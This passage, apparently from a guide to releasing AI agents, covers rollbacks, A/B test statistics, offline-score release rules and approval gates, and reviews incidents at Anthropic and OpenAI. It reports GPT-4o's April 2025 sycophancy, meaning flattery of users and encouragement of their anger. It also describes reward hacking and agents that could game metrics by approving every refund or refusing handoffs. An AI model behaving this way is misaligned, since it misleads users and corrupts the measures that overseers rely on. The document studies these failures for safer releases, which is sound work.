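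Lindon and Malek object that group sequential tests require a team to choose in advance the sample sizes at which it will check the results, and don't let it continue past the last check. Spotify's version allows checks at any time, but it still needs a good estimate of the final sample size, and the false alarm rate rises to about 7% if the test runs well past that estimate. The choice depends mainly on how the data arrives. Anytime-valid tests suit a canary that may need to stop at any minute, while Spotify's method is better for an A/B test with daily data and a planned end.

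### Rolling back an agent

On an ordinary website, engineers can often undo a bad release by sending traffic back to the old version. With an agent, this stops new errors but doesn't reverse actions the agent has already taken. The team therefore needs compensating actions, which repair or offset the earlier ones.

| What remains after the rollback | Compensating action | What it can't fix |
|---|---|---|
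| A refund to the wrong account | Ask the bank to recover the money and pay the right customer | The recipient may have spent it |
| A message with a false promise | Send a correction or honour the promise | The customer may have acted on it |
| A changed order record | Restore the earlier value | Another system may have used the wrong value |
| A false note in the agent's memory | Remove notes written by the candidate and check them | The incumbent may have read them already |

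These repairs depend on records the team must start keeping before the release. For each action, the harness should store the session, the agent's version, the earlier value and a unique identifier, so that the shop can list everything the candidate changed. The payment service should also refuse to process the same identifier twice, or a repair program that crashes and restarts could refund a customer twice.

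When rolling back a release, it is easy to overlook what the candidate saved to memory. If it saved a note saying that a customer is entitled to late refunds, the incumbent may follow that note for months after the rollback. The shop could keep the candidate's notes separate during the canary and merge them only if the release succeeds.

A delay can make an action easier to reverse. If the shop holds each refund until the nightly check has finished, it can cancel a wrong one before sending any money. Customers would wait up to a day longer, which may be acceptable for large refunds but annoying for small ones.

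The shop also has to decide what to do with open sessions. If the candidate is only slow, those sessions can finish on the version they started with. If it is sending money to the wrong people, the shop should block its payment tool immediately and pass the sessions to staff. Rolling back a tool can change the meaning of calls that are waiting for approval, as it did in the GitHub experiment, so the safest approach is to cancel all waiting calls and let the restored version create new ones.

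A rollback works only if the old version is still available, including its model, prompt, tools and memory format. A company that rents its model can lose the ability to roll back when the supplier retires that model. AWS recommends storing every part of a release under one label and automating the return to the previous version, so that it takes minutes. It also recommends triggering a rollback as a test, because an untried procedure may fail in an emergency. The shop's drill should include a wrong refund to a test account, to check that staff can find and correct it.

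CISA and its partners advise organisations to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains", in guidance quoted by TinyFish. The shop should therefore keep requiring human confirmation, even after the canary succeeds, for any action it has no workable way to repair, such as closing a customer's account.

### Two incidents at Anthropic

Anthropic has published two detailed accounts of releases that made Claude worse for weeks. *A postmortem of three recent issues* covers faults in Anthropic's serving infrastructure in August and September 2025, and the other account, discussed earlier, covers Claude Code's decline in 2026. In both cases, several problems overlapped.

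| Change | Started | Ended |
|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to the wrong servers | August 5, 2025 | Fix released from September 4 |
| A wrong setting corrupted some output | August 25, 2025 | September 2 |
| New code exposed a fault in how the model chose words | August 25 or 26, 2025 | September 4 for one model, September 12 for others |
| Claude Code used less reasoning by default | March 4, 2026 | April 7 |
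| Claude Code kept deleting its earlier reasoning | March 26, 2026 | April 10 |
| A prompt limited the length of Claude Code's messages | April 16, 2026 | April 20 |

The 2025 routing error sent short requests to servers Anthropic had set up for very long ones. At first it affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. A routine load-balancing change on August 29 made the error much more common, and in the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16% of requests. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Follow-up messages usually went to the same server, so some customers had repeated problems while others had none.

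The wrong setting caused Claude to insert Thai or Chinese characters into some English answers and make obvious errors in code. The third fault was harder to find because the same request could work once and fail the next time, and turning on debugging tools could change the result. A language model produces text by repeatedly choosing from a list of likely next words or word pieces. In December 2024, Anthropic added a workaround for a bug that sometimes removed the most likely option from the list. In August it removed the workaround because it believed it had fixed the cause, but this exposed a different bug in the compiler, the software that prepares programs for the chips.

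Anthropic already used benchmarks, safety tests, spot checks and small canary groups, but its evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations where the problems occurred. Symptoms also differed between platforms, and the company had no clear way to connect complaints with recent changes. When complaints jumped on August 29, nobody immediately suspected the routine traffic change. Trying that change on a canary group first, with separate results for each type of server, might have revealed the problem if the quality checks had been sensitive enough.

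Anthropic rolled back the faulty settings and code, including on Sonnet 4, where it had been unable to reproduce the compiler bug. It also replaced the approximate method for choosing words with an exact one and added a test for unexpected characters. It promised evaluations that better distinguish working systems from broken ones, continuous quality tests on live systems, and tools for investigating complaints without weakening privacy.

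In the 2026 incident the model's servers were working properly, so tests of the servers alone would not have found the faults.

Anthropic chose the lower reasoning setting deliberately, after internal tests showed slightly worse results but much shorter waits on most tasks. When users complained, the company first made the setting easier to see and change, but most people kept the default. It restored the higher setting after more users said they would rather wait. The lower setting would have passed a canary test that measured only speed and crashes.

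The reasoning bug appeared only after a session had been idle for more than an hour. Two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce. One affected how Anthropic's internal version handled queued messages, and the other changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning, which hid the bug in most command-line sessions even when staff tested the public version. Finding the cause took more than a week. The bug also stopped the system from reusing stored work, which Anthropic believes is why some customers reached their usage limits faster than expected.

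A one-hour canary could not have caught this bug, because no session that began during it could have been idle for more than an hour before the canary ended. A longer canary might still have missed the bug if the team looked only at the average for all sessions, without separate results for those that users resumed after a break.

Anthropic found the 3% drop from the length limits by testing the system prompt with individual lines removed. The drop appeared on both Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. A small canary would probably have had too few sessions to detect a drop of this size.

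Anthropic now plans to run broad evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to keep testing the effect of individual lines. More of its staff will use the exact public version of Claude Code. Changes that might make Claude less capable will get soak periods and gradual rollouts. Anthropic is also improving its automated code review, since Opus 4.7 found the reasoning bug when given all the relevant code, while Opus 4.6 did not.

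Leaving a small group of users on the old version for a few weeks after each release would be another useful safeguard. In March 2026, such a group could have helped Anthropic tell a real decline from ordinary variation in complaints. However, the team would have to maintain two versions, and some users would have to wait for improvements.

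## Measuring the effect with an A/B test

In an A/B test, the team randomly assigns customers to the candidate or the incumbent and compares the results, so any difference between the groups comes from either the versions or chance.

After the canary, the shop could serve the candidate to half its customers for two weeks. It should draw new groups instead of enlarging the canary group, so that both groups contain a similar share of customers who have already used the candidate.

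### What to randomise and whom to count

| Unit | Advantage | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Session | Gives the most independent observations | One customer may meet both versions, and notes saved by one can reach the other |
| User | Each customer has a consistent experience | Sessions from one customer resemble each other, so each adds less information |
| Organisation | Colleagues who share files use the same version | There are far fewer units, so the test needs many more sessions |

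The shop should randomise by customer, because some refunds take several sessions. A company that sells a coding agent to businesses should usually randomise by organisation, because two engineers may work on the same files.

*Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) reports a five-month A/B test of Javo, a sales agent for websites, with 14.8 million visitors to 100 sites. Returning visitors stayed in the same group throughout. Javo's maker ran the trial, which is a reason for caution about the sales figures, but much of the design is worth copying.

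The team must also decide which customers to count. Tannenbaum's main analysis included every visitor assigned to a group, even those who never opened the chat. The shop can leave out customers who never contact the agent, since the agent's version can't have affected them. But it must count everyone who opens a session, including those who give up after one message. Otherwise, a candidate that drove away customers with difficult requests would look better than it is.

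Tannenbaum's comparison of Javo with human sales staff counted only visitors who sent a message, and the two groups saw different chat windows. This weakens the comparison because the windows may have attracted different kinds of customers. The comparison between Javo and another AI model has less of this problem because both used the same window and greeting.

### Outcomes that suit agents

A test should have one main metric, chosen in advance, because each extra metric adds another chance of a false alarm. Four kinds of outcome suit agents:

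- Task done: the shop's records show the right result, whatever the agent's last message claims.
- Work kept: the code, document or booking is still in use a week or a month later.
- Human takeover: a person had to finish the job.
- Return with the same problem: the customer comes back within, say, seven days.

Each of these metrics can mislead when used alone. An agent can reduce takeovers by refusing to transfer anyone, and it can complete more refund requests by approving all of them. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) gives the example of a support agent whose main metric combines three of them. A problem counts as resolved only if the customer neither went to a human nor came back within seven days.

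Approval ratings are less reliable. Many customers don't answer surveys, and those who do may differ from the rest. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes a test at the bank Nubank that had 27,800 observations of whether customers managed without a human but only 2,000 of their satisfaction. Ratings are also easy to raise without improving the agent. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) notes that an agent can get better ratings by handing hard cases and frustrated customers to people. Customers may also like an answer that is bad for them. In OpenAI's A/B test, users favoured a GPT-4o update that proved too flattering.

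Time spent is an even worse metric for a refund agent, because a long session may mean that the customer is struggling. Even return visits are ambiguous, since people come back both when the agent helped them and when it failed the first time.

A guardrail metric is a measure that must not worsen by more than a set margin, whatever happens to the main metric. The shop's plan might look like this.

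| Role | Measure | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Main metric | Completion rate, checked against payment records | Must rise |
| Guardrail | Customers who return with the same problem within seven days | At most 0.5 percentage points higher |
| Guardrail | Refunds that break the shop's policy | At most 0.5 points higher |
| Guardrail | Refunds to the wrong account | At most 0.05 points higher |
| Guardrail | Average waiting time | At most 10% longer |
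| Validity check | Number of customers in each group | Consistent with an even split |

Spotify uses a similar plan. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) shows that a team doesn't need a stricter significance threshold for each added guardrail if all of them must pass, because a harmful change then has more chances to fail. But a good change also has more chances to fail. If it has an 80% chance of passing each of five independent tests, it will pass all five only 33% of the time. Raising each chance to 96% keeps the overall chance above 80%, but takes about 75% more data.

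A failed guardrail does not have to stop the release. *AgentX* (2026) describes a system that runs experiments on product recommendations. The system automatically blocks a change only for severe harm, sends moderate warnings to a person, and only monitors the remaining measures. The shop could have a person review slightly longer waits, but a clear rise in misdirected refunds should block the release.

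### How much data the test needs

To compare two completion rates, p₁ and p₂, the number of sessions needed in each group is roughly:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 sets the false alarm rate at 5%. The 0.84 sets the power, which is the chance of detecting a real difference of this size, at 80%. For a fall from 90% to 88%:

n = 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.1056) / 0.02² ≈ 3,800

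This calculation assumes that sessions are independent, but a customer with a complicated order may have several failed sessions in a row. If each customer has m sessions and the correlation between their outcomes is r, the team must multiply n by 1 + (m − 1)r. With four sessions per customer and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 1.6, so the shop needs about 6,100 sessions per group, from roughly 1,500 customers.

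If the shop randomises by customer but analyses the sessions as though they were independent, its margins of error will be too narrow. With these numbers, a test meant to have a 5% false alarm rate would have one of about 12%.

Randomising by organisation can require many more sessions. If each organisation had 160 sessions with a correlation of only 0.05, the factor would be almost 9, and the same test would need about 34,000 sessions per group.

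Detecting smaller effects also requires more data. To detect a rise from 90% to 91%, the shop needs about 13,500 independent sessions per group, or 21,600 after allowing for repeat customers. With 10,000 sessions a day in each group, it would collect that many in less than three days.

The shop should still run the test for two full weeks, because customers may ask for different things on weekends than on weekdays. Meta, for example, reads the results of its assistant tests after seven days. The shop must also wait seven days after the last session to count returning customers. It should fix the end date in advance, or use one of the sequential methods from the canary if it wants to be able to stop early.

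### Earlier behaviour and group sizes

Some customers have harder problems than others whichever version they use. If the shop knows how their sessions went before the test, it can remove part of that variation:

adjusted result = result − b × (customer's earlier result − average earlier result)

Here b is the slope of a line that predicts current results from earlier ones. If the correlation between the two is c, the adjustment reduces the variance by a fraction of c². With a correlation of 0.5, the shop would need a quarter less data, or about 4,600 sessions instead of 6,100. New customers have no history, so the actual reduction will be smaller.

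The adjustment must use only data from before the test. If the shop adjusted for the number of messages during the test, it could hide a real effect, because the candidate may have caused the extra messages.

Tannenbaum collected two months of earlier data for this purpose. The data also allowed an A/A test, in which both groups get the same version, so any consistent difference between them points to a fault in the assignment or the records. The test passed on 98 of the 100 sites.

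During the real test, the team should check that the group sizes match the intended split. Suppose the shop plans an even split of 20,000 customers but finds 10,300 in one group and 9,700 in the other. Chance would produce a gap this large only about once in 45,000 tests. One possible cause is that the candidate sometimes crashes before the harness records the session, which would remove some of its worst failures from the data. Schultzberg and colleagues treat this check as a condition for trusting any other result. The shop should count customers, not sessions, because a bad candidate may make people open more sessions.

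### When one group affects the other

An A/B test assumes that one customer's result doesn't depend on which version another customer gets. Agents can break this assumption because they share staff, files, memory and training data.

Suppose the incumbent passes 10% of sessions to staff and the candidate passes 15%. In an even split, staff receive 2,500 cases a day. If they can handle only 2,200, the queue grows for users in both groups, so the test shows no difference in waiting time. After a full release, staff would receive 3,000 cases a day and the delays would be much worse. A canary can miss a slowdown in a shared database for the same reason, because it affects both versions.

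An A/B test can miss a benefit that also reaches the control group. *Unbiased Experiments in Congested Networks* (2021) reports that limiting video quality reduced congestion when Netflix did it widely, but an A/B test on one crowded network showed almost no effect because both groups shared that network.

Adding participants may not make a test better at detecting a benefit. *Randomized Controlled Trials of Service Interventions* (Boutilier, Jónasson and colleagues, 2024) models trials in which participants sometimes need help from a limited number of staff. If the trial grows but the staff doesn't, participants wait longer for help and the measured benefit shrinks. Beyond a certain size, adding participants makes the trial less likely to detect the benefit. The shop could give each group its own staff, in proportion to its share of customers. Or it could switch all customers between versions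 on different days and compare the days, though it would need many switches.

Shared files cause a similar problem. If the candidate leaves a mess in a company's code, the incumbent may fail when it works on that code the next day. Randomising by organisation prevents this. Even when it randomises by customer, the shop should also keep each version's notes separate, as in the canary, because some notes may apply to many customers.

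Training can also mix the two groups' data. If the shop retrains both versions on all recent sessions, the incumbent learns from the candidate's work and the two become more alike. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) calls the resulting error "symbiosis bias". *A Common Misassumption in Online Experiments with Machine Learning Models* (2023) argues that training on pooled data is widespread in tests of recommendation systems. *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests* (2023) proposes weighting each training example by how likely it was to come from each group. It is easier for the shop to stop training both versions until the test ends.

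### Effects that change over time

Customers may try a new agent out of curiosity and then lose interest, or they may learn to use it better. Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, asked 1,893 people to reproduce a picture by writing instructions for an image model. People using DALL-E 3 came closer to the picture than people using the older DALL-E 2. Running the DALL-E 2 instructions on DALL-E 3 produced only 51% of the improvement. The other 49% came from people changing what they wrote.

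Recorded requests come from people who had adapted to the incumbent, which is a reason not to rely on replay alone. Users also need time to adapt to the candidate, so the first days of an A/B test can understate how well a good candidate performs. The participants in Jahani and colleagues' experiment adapted within 25 minutes, but they were making at least ten attempts at one task for a possible bonus. A customer who requests a refund twice a year will adapt much more slowly.

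The shop should therefore compare the effect in the first and second weeks. If the effect is still changing, the test should run longer. Comparing customers' first sessions with their fifth is less reliable, because customers who had a bad experience may never reach a fifth session.

Some harm appears only after the test ends. A customer may discover months later that the agent gave wrong advice about a warranty, and code that works today may be hard to maintain. Tannenbaum subtracted refunds and cancellations for 30 days after the trial ended. The shop can follow both groups' orders in the same way. After a release, it can also compare longer-term results with those of the small group it leaves on the incumbent.

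### Why "no significant difference" does not show safety

When a result is not statistically significant, the data are compatible with no effect, but they may also be compatible with serious harm, especially in a small test.

When Nubank tested a new model for its card-support agent, the share of sessions that customers finished without asking for a human rose by 8.82 percentage points. Satisfaction changed by −1.21 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −3.97 to +1.55. Because the interval includes a fall of almost 4 points, whether the new model "matched the incumbent on satisfaction", as Alcobaça and colleagues concluded, depends on how large a fall the bank would accept.

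In a non-inferiority test, the team first sets a margin, which is the largest drop it will accept. The candidate passes only if the confidence interval rules out a larger drop. Nubank's model would pass with a margin of 5 points but not with a margin of 2. The team must choose the margin before it sees the result, because afterward it could pick one that the candidate passes.

Suppose the shop would accept the candidate if it lowers the completion rate by less than 1 point, because the new model is cheaper.

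| Change in completion rate | 95% interval | Significant difference? | Non-inferior? |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 points | −3.0 to +2.0 | No | Not shown |
| −0.2 points | −0.8 to +0.4 | No | Yes |
| −0.6 points | −0.9 to −0.3 | Yes, worse | Yes |

The first two results would both count as "no significant difference", but only the second rules out a loss of 1 point. The third candidate is almost certainly worse, though by less than the margin. Spotify therefore also tests whether each metric has got worse.

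If the two versions are equally good, the shop needs about 14,100 independent sessions per group for an 80% chance of passing this test, or 22,600 after allowing for repeat customers. Testing for rare errors takes more sessions. To rule out a doubling of misdirected refunds, from 0.05% to 0.10%, the shop needs about 31,000 sessions per group even if every session is independent. To rule out a rise of one fifth, to 0.06%, it needs about 784,000, which would take 78 days. That is too long to wait for a result, which is another reason to block misdirected refunds in the payment code.

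Passing a test doesn't show that its margin was strict enough. In the comparison with human sales staff, 11.26% of the visitors who talked to Javo made a purchase or other conversion, against 11.20% for the humans. The result met the margin of −7%, but so would a fall to about 10.4%. Small losses can also add up. If the shop accepts a loss of just under 1 percentage point in each of ten releases, its completion rate could fall from 90% to nearly 80% without a failed test. Comparing the current version with a much older one every few releases would reveal the decline.

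### Can offline scores replace the test?

A/B tests take weeks and expose customers to versions that may be worse. Some teams want to release a change as soon as its offline scores improve.

The best evidence for relying on these scores comes from Nubank. Gupta and colleagues compared offline and live results for successive versions of an agent that answers questions about card deliveries. Customers were more satisfied with versions that failed less often offline. The two best versions cut offline failures by roughly 20–25 percentage points and raised satisfaction by about 37 points, while a version that hardly improved offline did almost no better with customers. Gupta and colleagues conclude that good offline tests reduce the need for live ones.

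The evidence covers only about ten versions, which combined different kinds of changes, and the team had already used the offline scores to drop weak candidates. Most of the gains were also large, so the results provide little evidence about a change that raises the score by 1 or 2 points.

Alcobaça and colleagues, also at Nubank, are more cautious. They use simulated customers to choose candidates and then run an A/B test. Across four versions of the delivery agent, simulated and live scores had a correlation of 0.74, but with only four versions, a standard 95% interval runs from about −0.77 to 0.99. The simulation was still useful for screening. The team tried 29 configurations in more than 16,000 simulated conversations, and the one they chose later did well with customers.

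Tests on simulated customers can also misestimate the size of an effect. In *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026) replaced the readers in old tests of news headlines with a language model. The model's raw answers recovered 39% of the effect on real readers. Calibrating the answers against human data closed the gap, but a new kind of change may need new human data. Persson et al. conclude that, unlike a test on people, which is "correct by design", a test on language models is correct only if its assumptions hold.

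### Spotify's rule for releasing on scores alone

In a paper published by Spotify in October 2026, Schultzberg argues that before a team could skip the A/B test, it would have to know whether past changes in an LLM judge's score predicted changes in customer outcomes. The team can check this with a log of earlier releases, each with an offline effect and an A/B test result. Agreement between the judge and human raters is not enough, because a judge might agree perfectly with people about which refund explanations are clearer even if clearer explanations have no effect on whether customers come back.

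Random error makes the relationship in such a log look weaker than it is. In Schultzberg's example, the true offline effects have a variance of 4 and measurement error adds 1. The true live effects have a variance of 0.09 and error adds another 0.09. If the offline effects really explain 60% of the variation in live effects, the log will show:

0.60 × (4 / 5) × (0.09 / 0.18) = 0.24

The correction subtracts the known error variances, 1 and 0.09, before calculating the relationship, and this brings the figure back to 60%. It relies on the two errors being independent. If a team scores the same sessions that it uses for the A/B test, the errors may be correlated and make a weak score look strong.

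Schultzberg then derives a rule with three outcomes. In the example, the average past change raised the score by 0.5 points and the live outcome by 0.05 points. For a new change that raises the score by x points, the predicted live effect is:

0.05 + 0.093 × (x − 0.5)

The prediction has a standard deviation of 0.216. If the score rises by 2 points, the predicted effect is +0.19 and the chance that the true effect is zero or negative is 19%. If it rises by 4 points, that chance is 4%. A team that accepts a 10% risk would follow these rules:

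- Ship the change if the score rises by at least 2.94 points.
- Drop it if the score falls by at least 3.02 points.
- Run an A/B test for anything in between.

Even with this fairly strong relationship, the rule lets a team ship 14% of changes and drop 6% without an A/B test, so the other 80% still need one. Setting reliable thresholds also takes a large log of past changes. In simulations, the share of harmful releases exceeded its 5% target for 20% of logs with 100 changes and 6% of logs with 400. Few teams have run even 100 comparable A/B tests.

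The changes must be comparable because mixing different kinds can create a false relationship. In one simulation, the score explained 72% of the variation in a group that resembled prompt changes, 2% in a group that resembled model changes, and 27% in the two groups combined. The combined figure was therefore misleading for both groups. When Schultzberg applied the rule from the combined groups to the model changes, 10.6% of the releases it approved were harmful, compared with a target of 5%.

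This rule can also give the wrong result if the judge is even slightly less accurate on one version. Suppose 63% of the incumbent's answers and 65% of the candidate's are good. The judge accepts 90% of the incumbent's good answers but only 87% of the candidate's, perhaps because it scores the new style lower. It also accepts 5% of each version's bad answers.

- Incumbent: 0.63 × 0.90 + 0.37 × 0.05 = 58.55%
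- Candidate: 0.65 × 0.87 + 0.35 × 0.05 = 58.30%

A real gain of 2 points now looks like a loss of 0.25. Adding more test tasks makes this estimate more precise but doesn't correct the error, so the team still needs human labels for both versions.

A team that ships high-scoring changes without A/B tests also stops learning how those changes affect customers, so it loses the evidence that would show when the rule stops working. Schultzberg simulated a case of reward hacking, in which developers find ways to raise the score without helping users. The share of harmful releases rose to 31%, instead of the promised 10%. The remaining A/B tests revealed the problem in only 1.7% of simulations, because they covered changes with middling scores. When the team A/B tested a random 40% of the changes it would otherwise have shipped directly, it detected the problem in 96% of simulations. The team must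 continue these random tests for as long as it uses the rule.

Schultzberg also tried the method on 183 old headline tests from the website Upworthy. An LLM judge rated how clearly each headline described its article, and the live outcome was how many people clicked. The score explained about 2% of the variation in clicks. The calculated threshold for shipping without an A/B test was a rise of 134 points, which is impossible on a 100-point scale, so every headline would have needed a test. The result shows that the rule can screen out a score that is too weak to use. It doesn't show that offline scores are useless in general, because clarity is an odd predictor of clicks.

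### Meta's layered framework

Meta has tested its offline forecasts against a larger set of live experiments. Li, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, divide the problem into three layers, to check in order:

1. The behaviour that the scoring model learns to predict must reflect the outcome the company cares about.
2. The scoring model must respond to real differences between candidate assistants.
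3. The test conversations, and the way the team combines their scores, must preserve the differences that appear in live experiments.

Better calibration in the third layer can't correct a poor choice in the first. If the shop's model accurately predicted long sessions, it would still be a bad way to judge whether customers got their refunds.

Meta's scoring model predicts whether a user will return within six hours. The team averages its scores over 4,832 fixed test cases, then combines them with other information, such as whether the candidate belongs to a more capable class of model than the current one. Li and colleagues then applied this formula, without changing it, to 113 comparisons from eight later experiments.

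| | Model's score alone | Combined forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted a change | 72 | 75 |
| Correct | 24 | 58 |
| Predicted the opposite of what happened | 31 | 0 |

The combined forecast caught 85% of the 68 significant changes found in the live experiments. Its F1, a measure that balances false alarms against missed changes, was 81.1%, compared with 34.3% for the model's score alone.

Most of that improvement came from comparisons between different classes of model, where the score alone almost always predicted the wrong direction. Within the same class, F1 rose only from 63.0% to 66.7%, and the data are also consistent with no improvement. This is the mixing problem that Schultzberg warns about, since the overall figure describes neither group well. It matters because Meta mainly uses the forecast to choose between training versions of one model or between system prompts, and these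 comparisons are usually within a class. Li and colleagues chose how to analyse the results after the experiments had finished, although they had made every forecast beforehand.

They recommend using the forecast to decide which candidates get an A/B test, and basing the launch decision on the experiment's results and human review. They also warn that "engagement is not user welfare." A customer who returns within six hours may be pleased with the agent or still waiting for a refund.

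The shop can use its offline scores in the same way while it builds its own log. For each release, it should record the kind of change, the change in each score and the A/B test result with its margin of error. It should include failed candidates too, since a log of successes alone could make the scores look much better than they are.

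## Deciding whether to release

The shop now has results from its tests, red team, replay, canary and A/B test, and they may conflict. An approval gate holds a change until a named person has reviewed stated evidence and approved it, or until that evidence satisfies a fixed rule. The gate can easily become a formality, for instance if the company has already announced the launch date and nobody at the review has the authority to postpone it.

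### What a working gate needs

- Criteria set in advance: as with the canary's stop rules and the A/B test's margins, the team writes down what the candidate must achieve before anyone sees the results.
- An owner who can refuse: one named person makes the decision, and that person's pay should not depend on meeting the launch date.
- A written record: it lists the exact version, the evidence, the known gaps, the decision and the reasons. If wrong refunds rise three months later, the shop can check what the owner knew.
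- An expiry date: an approval covers one version under current conditions. Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, points out that a supplier's new model or an updated document collection can alter behaviour without any change to the product's own code. The shop's approvals could lapse after 90 days, or at once if a listed part changes.
- A route for exceptions: if customers can suddenly see each other's orders, the shop needs a fix within the hour. An exception should name who granted it, when it ends and which tests the team still has to run. Without such a route, people will bypass the gate in an emergency and may keep doing so afterwards.

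### Matching the approval to the risk

A full review of every change would take too long, so teams sort changes into risk tiers. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) recommends choosing the tier before the evaluation too. The shop might use these tiers.

| Change | Evidence | Who approves |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of a greeting | Whole regression suite, with separate results for each kind of task, and a short canary | A fixed rule |
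| New tool that only reads data, such as parcel tracking | The same, plus a replay and red teaming of whatever the tool returns | An engineer from another team |
| New model, or permission to pay refunds without confirmation | The same, plus outside testers, a long canary, an A/B test and a rehearsed rollback | The head of payments |

A change's tier should depend on what the change could affect, not on its length. Anthropic limited the length of Claude Code's messages with a single line of text, which lowered one test score by 3%. A one-word change to the refund rules belongs in the top tier.

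Automatic gates cost little to run and apply the same criteria even on the evening before a launch, but they only check what somebody has decided to measure. People can notice unexpected problems, though they are slower and easier to pressure. A sensible division is to let automatic gates reject any candidate but approve only those in the lowest risk tier, leaving other approvals to people.

This also reduces approval fatigue. Release reviewers can lose concentration, just as staff who confirm refunds can. If a reviewer checks ten changes a day and 1 in 200 is harmful, they will see a harmful one about once every four working weeks. The shop can limit each person's reviews and occasionally submit a deliberately faulty candidate, as it does with refund proposals.

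### An automated gate over 38 runs

Maiorano (2026), in *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate*, followed an automatic gate for four weeks on a marketing assistant that was still in development. Each code change merged into the main version triggered a set of test conversations. The gate promoted a build if it met all five of these thresholds:

- It completed at least 80% of tasks.
- It kept track of the earlier conversation in at least 90% of the research tests that needed it.
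- It responded within 15 seconds at the 95th percentile.
- It passed at least 95% of safety tests.
- It cited a source in at least 80% of the answers that needed one.

A score below 70% of its threshold led to a rollback, and a smaller miss held the build for a person to review. In 38 runs, the gate rolled back the first two builds, promoted the other 36 and held none. The two rejected builds completed 100% of their tasks but cited sources in only 50% of the answers that needed them, so a gate without the citation measure would have promoted them.

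This is a good argument for checking several things separately, but two failures of the same kind are little evidence that the gate works in general. Maiorano also used the gate's own thresholds to define a severe failure, so the study can't show whether they were set correctly. They look loose, because the assistant completed about 92–95% of tasks before the study, and a build could lose 12 points and still pass. If the shop used the same threshold, a build that cut completion from 90% to 81% would pass and add 1,800 failed sessions a day. A gate should therefore compare the candidate with the incumbent as well as with a fixed minimum.

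Two people also judged 60 of the assistant's responses without seeing the gate's verdicts. Maiorano measured each person's agreement with the gate using Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and got 0.17 and 0.00. This is partly because the gate had failed 16 responses for taking too long, which a reader can't see in the text. More worryingly, an LLM judge rejected 9 of the 40 responses that the gate had accepted, for faults such as invented product features and answers that broke off early.

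The published pseudocode treats a low number as bad for every measure, including waiting time, so taken literally it would roll back fast builds. The real gate promoted fast builds, so it must have worked differently. A team should still test its gate on builds it knows to be good or bad before relying on it.

### How OpenAI released a sycophantic GPT-4o

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter people and agree with them whether or not they are right. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, praise bad ideas and encourage users' anger and doubts.

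OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company reviewed models before release at the time. It ran offline tests of skills such as mathematics and coding. Specialists in model behaviour talked to each candidate model, which OpenAI called a "vibe check". Safety tests could block a launch, but they mostly covered malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide. Tests for deception and made-up facts mainly tracked progress. The last step was a small A/B test, which measured ratings, preferences and usage.

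The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including new ways to use customer feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The offline results generally looked good, and users in the A/B test liked the candidate. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) cites four employees who said these users were also more likely to come back each day. Some of the expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, although it had published rules telling models to avoid it. The company weighed the testers' impressions against the numbers and launched because of the positive signals from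 users.

Accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI writes that its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If the employees are right, the testers had named the problem, and OpenAI could have written a test for it before the launch.

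The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

The rollback restored a version from late March that was also too flattering, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. OpenAI did not go back further because it wanted to keep that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding. Comparing each candidate only with its predecessor would have made the fault hard to notice, because the predecessor already had it.

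### What OpenAI promised and what it did

OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, consider an opt-in "alpha" phase, broaden its tests, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

The best evidence of change is in OpenAI's testing. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published three months later, reports sycophancy scores of 0.145 for GPT-4o and 0.052 for its replacement, where lower is better. In early A/B tests, sycophancy was 69% less common for free users and 75% for paying users. The *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* lists further tests that accompanied an October 2025 update, including one for emotional reliance. Before releasing GPT-5.4, OpenAI piloted the deployment simulation described earlier.

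OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward when it trained GPT-5. If the same grader produced both the training scores and the test results, the model may have learned to score well with that grader without becoming as honest as the results suggest. A team that trains on a measure should keep a separate one, such as fresh human labels, for the release decision.

It is harder to tell whether behaviour problems now block launches, since companies rarely announce the releases they cancel. OpenAI launched GPT-5 even though its faster model was significantly worse than GPT-4o at avoiding threatening hate speech and sexually exploitative content. The company said that another of its models, o4-mini, did about as badly on hate speech, that staff had judged the sexually exploitative content to be of low severity, and that it would work on both. Those may be good reasons, but outsiders can't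 tell whether OpenAI would have accepted them before it saw the results. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) similarly asked who had authorised the April update and what threshold it had to meet.

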